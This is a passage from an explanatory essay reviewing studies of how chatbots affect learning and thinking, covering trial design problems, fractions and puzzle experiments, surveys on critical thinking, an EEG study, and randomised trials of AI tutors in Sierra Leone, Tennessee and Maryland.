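A trial of AI needs a comparison group that doesn't use it, and such a group becomes harder to find as AI spreads. In the Turkish school, a teacher and a staff member watched each class that had laptops, to stop students from opening other websites. At Middlebury, proctors had students put their phones away. This supervision works for an hour or two, but researchers can't watch a thousand teenagers do their homework for a year.

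People in a study's control group may use AI by accident, even if they mean to avoid it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology and chemistry, warns that search engines now contain AI, so a control group with ordinary internet access may be getting AI's help. It adds that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours. Drug trials usually avoid this problem because patients can't buy the experimental drug themselves.

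Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share *t* of the treatment group and a share *c* of the control group use AI, and that using it changes a person's test score by *d* standard deviations. The average score then moves by *td* in the treatment group and by *cd* in the control group, so the difference that researchers measure is only

(*t* − *c*) × *d*.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

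16 / ((*t* − *c*) × *d*)² people.

(The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.)

Suppose AI use has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the harm in Turkey, and 95% of the treatment group use AI. If 5% of the control group also use it, each group needs about 494 people. If half of the control group use it, each needs about 1,975, and if three quarters do, each needs 10,000. The effect on each user stays the same, but the necessary sample grows about twentyfold because the two groups differ less in their AI use.

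Middlebury has too few students for a long trial of this kind. Suppose the college gave half its students a chatbot and 95% of them used it. If 82.5% of the other half used AI anyway, as students there did in the 2024–25 survey, the trial would need 25,600 people in each group, while the college has about 2,760 students in total.

The real problem could be somewhat smaller or larger than these figures indicate, because they assume that AI users in both groups use it equally heavily and that researchers randomly assign individual pupils. In a school, researchers often have to assign whole classes, which requires more pupils because classmates tend to resemble one another. A researcher who knows *t* and *c* can estimate *d* by dividing the measured difference by *t* − *c*, but this magnifies the random error along with the effect. The estimate also applies only to people whose AI use depended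 on the trial, and they may be unusual in a school where nearly everyone already uses AI.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims. That would raise the 16 in the formula to about 27, and the number of people from 10,000 to nearly 17,000. The paper also warns that a company may update its model during a trial, so that students use a different version in May than in January, and suggests fixing the version in advance. This makes the result easier to interpret, but a long trial may end up testing a version that the public has stopped using.

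Some people now refuse to take part in studies that require them to work without AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by having them do some tasks with it and others without. METR (2026) reported that the data had become unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't properly time those who ran several AI agents at once. The developers who stayed away were probably among those AI helps most, so the trial is likely to have understated the benefit.

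Research on social media had a similar problem earlier. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, including Orben and Narayanan (of the "normal technology" view), note in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects. Many of the trials ask people to leave a platform for a few weeks, which may be far too short to undo an effect that built up over years. People who leave also still live among those who stayed, so they may still be exposed to the platform's effects, like a non-smoker in an office full of smokers.

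Researchers who lack a control group can still compare one kind of chatbot with another, a comparison the Turkish trial also included. A school can use the results to decide which chatbot to buy, but not to learn whether its pupils would learn more without one. That question becomes harder to answer as fewer pupils go without a chatbot.

### People judge AI's effect on themselves badly

Research is slow, and users can't always tell for themselves whether AI is good for them. The Turkish students who used GPT Base did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less. Those who used GPT Tutor did no better than students without AI, but thought they had done significantly better. Experienced adults can also misjudge how AI affects their speed. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes METR's earlier trial, from 2025, in which software developers took 19% longer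 with AI but believed it was making them faster.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) studied whether a chatbot's design affects this. They assigned 85 people aged 19 to 27, most of them students, to one of four chatbots. A standard chatbot gave full answers, a second asked users to explain each answer back in their own words, a third confronted them with counterarguments, and a fourth gave hints. Each person spent several minutes learning an academic concept and tackled a logic puzzle about weighing coins, with the two tasks in random order.

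People with the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but scored only 1.90 out of 3 when they had to show it. On the puzzle they scored 1.40 out of 4. Those who had to explain the concept back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36. One user of the standard chatbot said it simplified things so that you "don't use that much brain cells". People can easily mistake following a clear explanation for being able to reproduce it.

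Each group had only about 21 people, and the differences in scores on the concept could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer for the puzzle, where users of the hints chatbot did much better than users of the standard one. The standard chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the quizzes and summaries the others offered, so more than one feature may have affected the scores. Because nobody worked without AI, the experiment can't show that chatbots make people more overconfident than textbooks do. It does suggest a chatbot's design can change how well people judge what they have learned.

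The Middlebury experiment is the best evidence on the other side. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. Students allowed to use AI gave an average estimate close to the measured gain, while those not allowed to use it guessed too high. This may be partly luck, because people who always expect AI to help will be right whenever it does, as it did here. But the groups of students who gained most also thought they had gained most, which general optimism wouldn't explain. Experience with AI may therefore improve people's judgement of its effects, at least over an hour's work.

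Nobody has shown that it does so over years, or in cases where AI does harm. Researchers still depend heavily on self-reports, and 88 of the 132 results that Fan and colleagues pooled came from self-rated scales. Those results were similar on average to those from standardised tests, and there may be no better way to measure motivation or confidence than asking. But there are better ways to measure lost learning, and the Turkish students show why that matters. Orben and Matias want the public to report harms to registries, but a student who thinks the chatbot is helping her learn has no reason to report it.

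## What is known about AI's effects on thinking?

A chatbot may improve a student's homework without teaching her anything, even if she believes she is learning. Headlines about AI and the brain tend to conflate four outcomes. Performance with AI is how well people do a task while they have the chatbot. Performance after removal is how well they do the same kind of task once they no longer have it. Memory of the material is how much they can recall of what they read or wrote. Lasting general ability is how well they reason, read or remember months later, on tasks unrelated to the original one.

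Using AI can affect a person's decisions, memory and general reasoning ability in different ways. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tenancy agreement may make a better decision, remember little of the agreement later, and still reason as well as before. Only a lasting decline in general ability would justify saying that AI makes people worse thinkers, and hardly any researchers have measured whether this happens.

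### Ten minutes of fractions

The clearest evidence on what happens after people lose access to a chatbot comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They ran three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Each trial measured performance with AI and then, immediately afterwards, without it.

In the first trial, people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could press a button to skip a problem. They earned the same fee whatever they answered, so there was no penalty for a wrong guess, and the researchers treated skipping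 as giving up.

People with the chatbot solved more problems and skipped fewer than people without it, but on the final problems, which everyone did without AI, the chatbot group solved fewer and skipped more.

| Trial | People analysed | Correct: AI group | Correct: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
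| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from GPT-5. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions remained in the AI group.

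The second trial fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI group got its chatbot. It also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the AI group lost the chatbot. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are). That is about as large as the harm from GPT Base in the Turkish school. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

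In the third trial, people answered questions about pairs of short texts, like those in the American SAT exam. Those who had just lost access to the chatbot got fewer right and skipped more. Accuracy therefore fell in all three trials, but the evidence that AI makes people give up comes from only two, one of which had the faulty exclusion rule.

Skipped problems count as unsolved, so more skipping can lower the number of correct answers. In each trial, skipping rose by about half as much as correct answers fell. Up to half of the apparent loss of ability might therefore come from people skipping problems they could have solved.

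Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why participants stopped trying. Instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. But annoyance might be enough to explain the skipping. Participants received a flat fee of $2.60, so those who had just lost an AI that did the work had little reason to carry on. The control group lost only a sidebar, which mattered much less.

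The fall in accuracy may be due more to missed practice. One of the three final fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared in the practice round. Participants in the control group had either solved it then or got it wrong and seen the solution, while many in the AI group had presumably just copied the answer.

Results also seemed to depend on what people asked the chatbot for. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People who had the chatbot but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, far more than the control group, who also worked without AI. As at Middlebury, people had chosen how to use the chatbot, so the groups probably differed from the start, even though three easy problems hadn't shown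 a difference. The results therefore don't establish that asking for hints is safe.

Nobody in these trials took a second test an hour or a day later, so the effect may not have lasted until dinner.

### A similar experiment with a more reluctant chatbot

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment with 704 British adults, run in August 2026. Deskilling is losing an ability, or failing to develop it, because a tool does the work. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. People practised ten fraction problems, some with an AI assistant, and then solved six new ones alone. Like Liu and colleagues, the researchers measured performance both with AI and immediately after its removal.

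People who practised with the basic version of the assistant got 62% of the final problems right, compared with 65% for people who practised without it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

This study was too small to contradict the earlier result. Maier and colleagues chose their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.2, as in the second fractions trial, a comparison of this size would miss it about half the time. The products also differed. This assistant offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only when explicitly asked, and fewer than 40% of the people with the basic version ever asked. They also knew from the start that they would take a test alone.

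The researchers mainly wanted to know whether they could discourage people from taking full answers while keeping those answers available. After each problem, some people saw a short message describing how they had just used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The message roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of solving a final problem by about half. After taking one full answer, people who saw no messages took the next one too about 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw them. The researchers also tried awarding ten points for a problem solved alone or with guidance, but only one point after a full answer. This had no detectable effect on how often people took full answers or on the final test.

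The evidence for the messages is promising but weak. Both results were statistically significant on a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction, but would have narrowly missed significance on the more usual two-sided test. People who saw the messages but had no points scheme scored 67%, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. At best, the messages seem to have undone a harm that the study couldn't clearly detect.

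### Following a chatbot that is wrong

In both fractions experiments, the chatbot had the right answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do when AI is wrong. They call adopting an AI's answer without examining it "cognitive surrender". They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people hand a mental task to an outside aid, such as a notebook, calculator or chatbot, but stay in charge of the reasoning. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, measured performance while using AI.

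All participants tried seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people want to say ten. Some participants could consult ChatGPT on the same page. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

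In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71% when it had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people who worked alone.

The 80% figure overstates the harm. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to come up with by themselves, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed bad advice would have made the same mistake alone. Others may have checked the explanation and found it convincing, which isn't surrender. The harm the experiment demonstrates is a drop in accuracy of about 14 points, from 46% to 32%.

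The gain from good advice was larger, at about 25 points. If *r* is the share of puzzles the chatbot gets right, having access to it raises a person's average score when

25 × *r* > 14 × (1 − *r*),

which is true whenever *r* is above about 0.36. This chatbot was right only half the time, and people who had it still solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, more than people without it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be sensible. The trouble comes when people can't tell which questions the chatbot is bad at, since their confidence in the first experiment didn't fall noticeably as they met more wrong answers.

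People can check more carefully than they usually do. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for participants without money or feedback.

The later experiments also provide rough evidence about unaided thinking, with no sign of a sharp drop. Each participant faced one puzzle, at a random point, without the chatbot. Under ordinary conditions, participants solved 47% of these puzzles in the second experiment and 42% in the third, close to the 46% solved by people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot. However, these were different people, and some faced the unaided puzzle before they had used AI at all.

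### When the chatbot arrives

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a broader test of thinking than a puzzle with one right answer. Participants imagined being city councillors deciding whether to drop lawsuits against a company that had polluted the town's water, in return for the company dealing with the damage. They had seven documents of varying reliability, including a campaign group's pamphlet, a union's resolution and a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

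Some participants had 10 minutes for the task and others had 30. A chatbot with access to all the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. The essay score was mainly a count of valid arguments, with extra points for citing documents and judging how far to trust them. Straight afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could from memory.

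| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People in a hurry wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start, while people with half an hour did better if they began without it. This reversal is statistically significant, but none of the differences between individual groups' essay scores at 30 minutes is. The evidence on memory is somewhat stronger, as people with half an hour who had the chatbot throughout recalled about one document fewer than those who never had it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

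An early answer may have narrowed what people went on to consider. People who lost the chatbot after ten minutes still had twenty minutes to think alone, the same as those who got it at the end. But when Zhi and colleagues counted only arguments that the chatbot hadn't supplied, early users with half an hour had 0.3 more than early users with ten minutes. For late users, the extra time added 1.8 arguments.

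Among people given half an hour, those who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of the late users had argued only against the company's offer before they got the chatbot, then added arguments for the offer that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. In this respect, people who had already formed a view seem to have thought better with AI than without it.

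At the end, participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, although their essays did. This casts doubt on surveys that rely on such ratings.

### What the surveys can't settle

Many of the claims that AI weakens critical thinking are based on two such surveys. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) how they used AI in their jobs. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. Zhi and colleagues add that workers with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The workers were reporting their effort on particular tasks, so the survey did not directly measure any of the four outcomes.

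Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, studied 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores. The pattern was strongest among younger participants. The study comes closer to measuring general ability, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the scores came from a self-assessment scale. The report calls research on the subject "nascent".

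Even with better tests, a correlation between AI use and weaker thinking wouldn't show what caused it. AI might weaken thinking, or people who find thinking hard might rely more on AI. Something else, such as a rushed job, might also lead people both to use AI and to reason carelessly.

An invented example shows how a harmless chatbot could look harmful. Suppose that 100 strong reasoners score 70 on a test and 100 weak reasoners score 50, and that AI has no effect on anyone's score. If 30 of the strong reasoners and 60 of the weak ones use AI heavily, the heavy users' average is

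(30 × 70 + 60 × 50) / 90 ≈ 57,

while everyone else's is

(70 × 70 + 40 × 50) / 110 ≈ 63.

A survey would find that heavy users score six points lower, and a headline could blame AI for all six.

People's existing traits probably affect how much they rely on AI. Maier and colleagues found that people who felt less confident of managing without AI asked for full answers much more often. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who did worse on a short intelligence test were more likely to go along with the chatbot's mistakes. Years of using AI might have shaped some of these traits, but people differed in confidence and intelligence long before chatbots existed.

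Gerlich also reports that cognitive offloading "mediates" the link. Heavy AI users hand over more of their thinking, people who do so score lower, and this statistically accounts for much of the connection. The result is consistent with AI leading people to offload, which then weakens their thinking, but it is about as consistent with people who dislike hard thinking offloading whatever they can and therefore using AI more.

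*Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested people with seven reasoning questions rather than relying only on self-ratings. Those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower. The correlation was −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, so agreement with that statement accounts for about 13% of the variation in scores. But people who have always given up quickly on puzzles might score badly and blame AI for their impatience. The survey can't rule this out because it didn't test the same people before they started using AI.

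### The brain study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) has done more than any other study to spread the idea that chatbots harm the brain. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which relies on sensors on the scalp, to record the brain's electrical activity while people wrote essays. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), 54 adults wrote in three 20-minute sessions over four months, so each person wrote for only an hour in total.

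*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users had the weakest neural connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was less closely linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays. PAUSE adds that they had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt" because ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later had to write without it. But only 18 people were left for that final session, the only part of the study that bears on thinking after AI is removed.

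The memory finding is plausible and fits what Zhi and colleagues found in a larger sample. The connectivity finding is easy to overinterpret. Using the brain less during a task isn't evidence of damage, just as taking the bus three times instead of walking isn't evidence of muscle damage. The same caution applies to *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025), in which about 40 people rated their own mental engagement in a task. ChatGPT users averaged 2.95 out of 5 and the others 4.19, roughly as one would expect if a chatbot had done much of the work.

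In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the study's small sample, its EEG analysis and inconsistencies in its reported results. They also question whether others could reproduce the analysis from the details given. These criticisms don't prove the findings wrong, but 18 people are far too few to support claims about ChatGPT's effects on brains in general. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* concludes that irreversible decline caused by AI is still a hypothesis.

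### The missing years

*A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 565 empirical papers on digital technology in general and another 22 on AI. All 22 AI papers were one-off studies, and only two had any part that lasted at least a few weeks. Most compared different people at a single point in time. The AI papers relied on self-reports even more than the older research did, and they included little or no work on young children.

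Žnidarič and colleagues searched only for negative effects, so their review can't show whether AI does more harm than good. But even though they were looking specifically for harm, they found no study of AI that had followed people's thinking for a year.

Some longer studies follow professionals, though they concern particular skills. The International AI Safety Report describes one of clinicians who began using AI to help them spot tumours. Three months later, their detection rate without AI had fallen by 6 percentage points. Maier and colleagues identify the doctors as experienced endoscopists looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study measured how they performed without AI after months of using it, rather than minutes, in real work with serious consequences. But it was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might also have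 contributed to the fall. The software also marked suspicious spots on a screen, which is quite unlike talking to a chatbot.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists with similar results. The specialists became more productive at first, and then their expertise gradually eroded. Both studies suggest that even experts can lose skills they don't use. Neither shows whether a doctor who gets worse at reading scans also gets worse at unrelated reasoning, such as thinking through her mortgage, as she would if she were losing general ability.

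The short experiments show that using a chatbot can worsen unaided performance, and that this can happen within 15 minutes. They can't show how large the effect would be after years of use. Multiplying the effect of one session by the number of sessions doesn't work, because a loss of 0.2 standard deviations per session would add up to an absurd 20 standard deviations after a hundred sessions. The effect must level off at some point, and it might fade between sessions or shrink as people learn when not to use the chatbot.

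Whether the effect lasts depends on why people did worse. If they were mostly annoyed at losing GPT-5, the effect should be gone by the next day and might not grow with years of use. If they did worse because they had missed practice, each session would leave them a little further behind where they could have been. An adult who learned fractions at school could probably recover with an afternoon's revision, but a ten-year-old who has never learned them would have nothing to revise and would start algebra without knowing them.

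Researchers could begin to tell these explanations apart by bringing the same people back a day later and again after a month. Liu and colleagues call for such studies, which would follow people over many sessions.

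## What is known about AI's effects on schooling?

When the research organisation RAND surveyed American schools in 2025, 54% of middle and high school students said they used AI for school, and 53% of English, maths and science teachers said they used it for teaching, according to Barnard, Fesler and Loeb in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *AI is in nearly every classroom* gives a figure of up to 84% for high school students alone by mid-2025. It adds that schools often buy AI tools with little independent evidence about their long-term effects on learning.

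There is little evidence about AI's effects on schooling. Barnard and colleagues cite a review that found more than 800 papers on AI in K–12 education, of which only 20 used methods strong enough to show what AI had caused. None of the 20 tested AI tools used by students in an American K–12 school. The studies of such tools took place at universities or in other countries. Most looked at short tasks, and many tested people while they still had the AI or shortly afterwards.

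The evidence on AI tools for teachers is somewhat better. Several of the 20 studies took place in American schools. In one randomised experiment described by Barnard and colleagues, teachers with ChatGPT spent less time preparing lessons, and outside reviewers rated their materials about as highly as those of teachers without it. A head teacher could reasonably buy a lesson-planning tool on that basis, but until recently one considering an AI tutor would have had to rely on studies of undergraduates or of pupils abroad.

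### Three trials of AI tutors

In 2026 researchers reported three large randomised trials of AI tutors, with very different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the most favourable results, from a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's chatbot Gemini that mostly answers pupils with questions.

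In these lessons, teachers introduced a topic, had pupils work on it in pairs with Gemini, led a class discussion and summed up. Google and Fab AI asked them to do this in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests. The Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the year group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

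Google and Fab AI equate this eight-week gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra progress. Their estimate assumes that pupils in poorer countries typically advance by only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the research organisation Accelerate equated 0.11 standard deviations to about three months of learning in an Arizona school district. At that rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would equal seven months of learning.

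Google has a stake in the result because it makes Gemini, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and left the testing to others. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists scores from both the first and the final test for only 1,423 pupils, about 81% of those who enrolled. The other classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the tablets and computers, the pair work or the novelty. Teachers reported that pupils rushed to class for the Gemini sessions, but nobody knows whether that would have lasted a year.

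The trial in Tennessee lasted much longer, running for two school years in 18 middle schools. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khan Academy's online lessons and exercises together with Khanmigo, the AI tutor that Khan Academy launched in 2023. The pupils were behind in maths and already had remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes scheduled every day. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available to give hints but not answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons.

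Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more over a school year, and about 0.08 in the second year. Some left the remedial programme when their maths improved, but the researchers rightly kept counting them, which makes the measured gain smaller. They estimate a gain of 0.14 for a pupil who took part throughout the second year. Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers this larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a fair estimate of what the programme does for pupils who stay in it, but a district deciding whether to adopt the programme should expect a gain closer to the smaller figures.

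It is hard to give the AI much credit for either, because Khan Academy seems to produce similar gains per hour of practice without an AI tutor, and these pupils rarely used theirs. Although 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, the typical pupil sent it no messages on two thirds of the days they practised. Even among sessions where pupils made a mistake, they wrote to it in only 17%. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often pupils used it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

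At the University of Maryland, students who had access to an AI tutor got lower grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. (Jing Liu, an education researcher, is not the Liu of the fractions experiments.) Half the instructors, chosen at random, added a study assistant based on GPT-4o to their course websites. It drew on the course materials, and students could choose whether to use it.

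Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant, and recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, the loss in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others.

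Brendan Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that hardly anyone used the assistant. Only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If it had harmed only its users, a loss of 0.29 averaged over everyone would require a loss of

0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

for each user. That would take an average student to the bottom 3% of the class, which a few questions to a chatbot can't plausibly do.

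Most of the difference must therefore have some other cause. Jing Liu and colleagues point to the wider use of AI at the university. An official assistant might have convinced students that ChatGPT was acceptable too, lowering grades even among those who never opened the assistant. Or the two groups of instructors may have differed. If the average grade varies from one instructor to another by 0.4 standard deviations, two random groups of 15 instructors would differ by more than 0.29 standard deviations about one time in twenty by chance. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of that variation but leaves fewer instructors to compare.

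Participation has a similar weakness, because it counts quizzes, discussion posts and assignments, which some instructors set more of than others. Maryland was right to test the assistant before giving it to all 40,000 students, but the trial is poor evidence that using such an assistant lowers grades.

### Why the results differ

The three trials tested such different arrangements that all of their results could be roughly right.

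| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Who decided when to use the AI | The teacher | The pupil, during set practice sessions | The student |
| Actual use | 69% reached 12 hours | Typical pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Remedial lessons, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
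| Measure | Test based on the curriculum | Standard national test | Final grades |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.29 to −0.37 |

The most obvious difference is how much people used the AI. In Sierra Leone it was part of the lesson, and classes averaged about 15 hours. In Tennessee pupils who were stuck had to decide to ask for help, and most of the time they didn't. Low use has also been a problem with younger children. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which elementary school pupils used an AI literacy tutor either alone or with an in-person tutor. LA School Report, apparently describing the same trials, puts average use at about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although pupils were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions.

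More use doesn't guarantee more learning, however. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the in-person tutors in Robinson's trials got children to use the programme more, but the children's reading did not improve. Barshay describes another of Jing Liu's studies, in which 6,000 Arizona middle schoolers had access to Goblins, a maths site with an AI tutor that can talk. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, and these pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But the study did not assign pupils to different levels of use, and children who do their maths practice probably get better marks with or without an AI tutor.

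Teachers may also help by designing AI tools, as well as by making pupils log on. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design the AI for their own courses. Some built tutors that set practice problems, and others had students interview simulated people in a business case. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce these tools immediately or at least a term later. Scores in supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and 0.32 when each student did. These are large gains compared with the median of 0.10 that Li and colleagues cite for randomised trials of school programmes.

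Two differences may explain why the study by Li and colleagues seems to contradict the one from Maryland. Both took place at universities and let instructors adapt the AI, but few Maryland instructors adapted it much. Only two ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it. Li and colleagues required each instructor to submit a design that went beyond allowing ChatGPT. They also compared each class with earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor, so a harsh marker couldn't make the AI look bad, as one could have at Maryland.

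Li and colleagues attribute their result to giving instructors control. This may be correct, but their trial didn't test it, because it compared classes that had instructor-designed AI with classes that did not yet have it, and no class received a tool designed by someone else. The instructors were volunteers, who were presumably more enthusiastic about AI than the average lecturer, and they wrote their own exams. The result for classes only just reached statistical significance, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.51.

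The trials also differ in what the AI replaced. Each measures how much more people learn with the tool than they would have without it, so an AI lesson that teaches as much as a good teacher does will show a large benefit only where the usual lesson is poor. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and those in the trial said that Gemini had added to their knowledge. Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier educational software also helped most where it replaced especially weak teaching, and that a maths chatbot on WhatsApp raised pupils' progress in Ghana by about 0.36 standard deviations. In 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, by contrast, the comparison classes were already using some kind of maths software. At Maryland, students who used the assistant were more likely than their classmates to say that they asked their instructors fewer questions and sent them fewer messages, so the AI may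 have replaced some of their contact with a person who knew the subject.

The tests differed too. Pupils usually improve more on a test of what they have just been taught than on a general one, which would make gains look larger in the Sierra Leone trial than in the Tennessee one. Final grades at Maryland reflected coursework as well as knowledge, so a student who skipped the online quizzes could have lost marks without having learned any less.

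Some designers try to protect learning by restricting the tool. Barnard and colleagues conclude that AI tutors which give hints are more likely to support lasting learning than those which give answers. The Turkish trial fits this view, since a hint-giving tutor avoided the harm that an ordinary chatbot did. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a limit on when students could use a tutor. They had 334 university students prepare for an exam that paid for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who first had to read on their own. The two findings are compatible because one concerns whether a tutor gives answers and the other concerns when students can use it.

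The benefits may also depend on pupils' starting ability. In Sierra Leone, the effect of Gemini was 0.195 larger for each additional standard deviation of initial maths ability. On that estimate, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one equally far below gained almost nothing (about 0.06). Google and Fab AI acknowledge that this is the opposite of what they want, and suspect that weaker pupils lack the motivation and the reading and computer skills to benefit. In Tennessee, where everyone in the programme was behind, Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference between stronger and weaker pupils.

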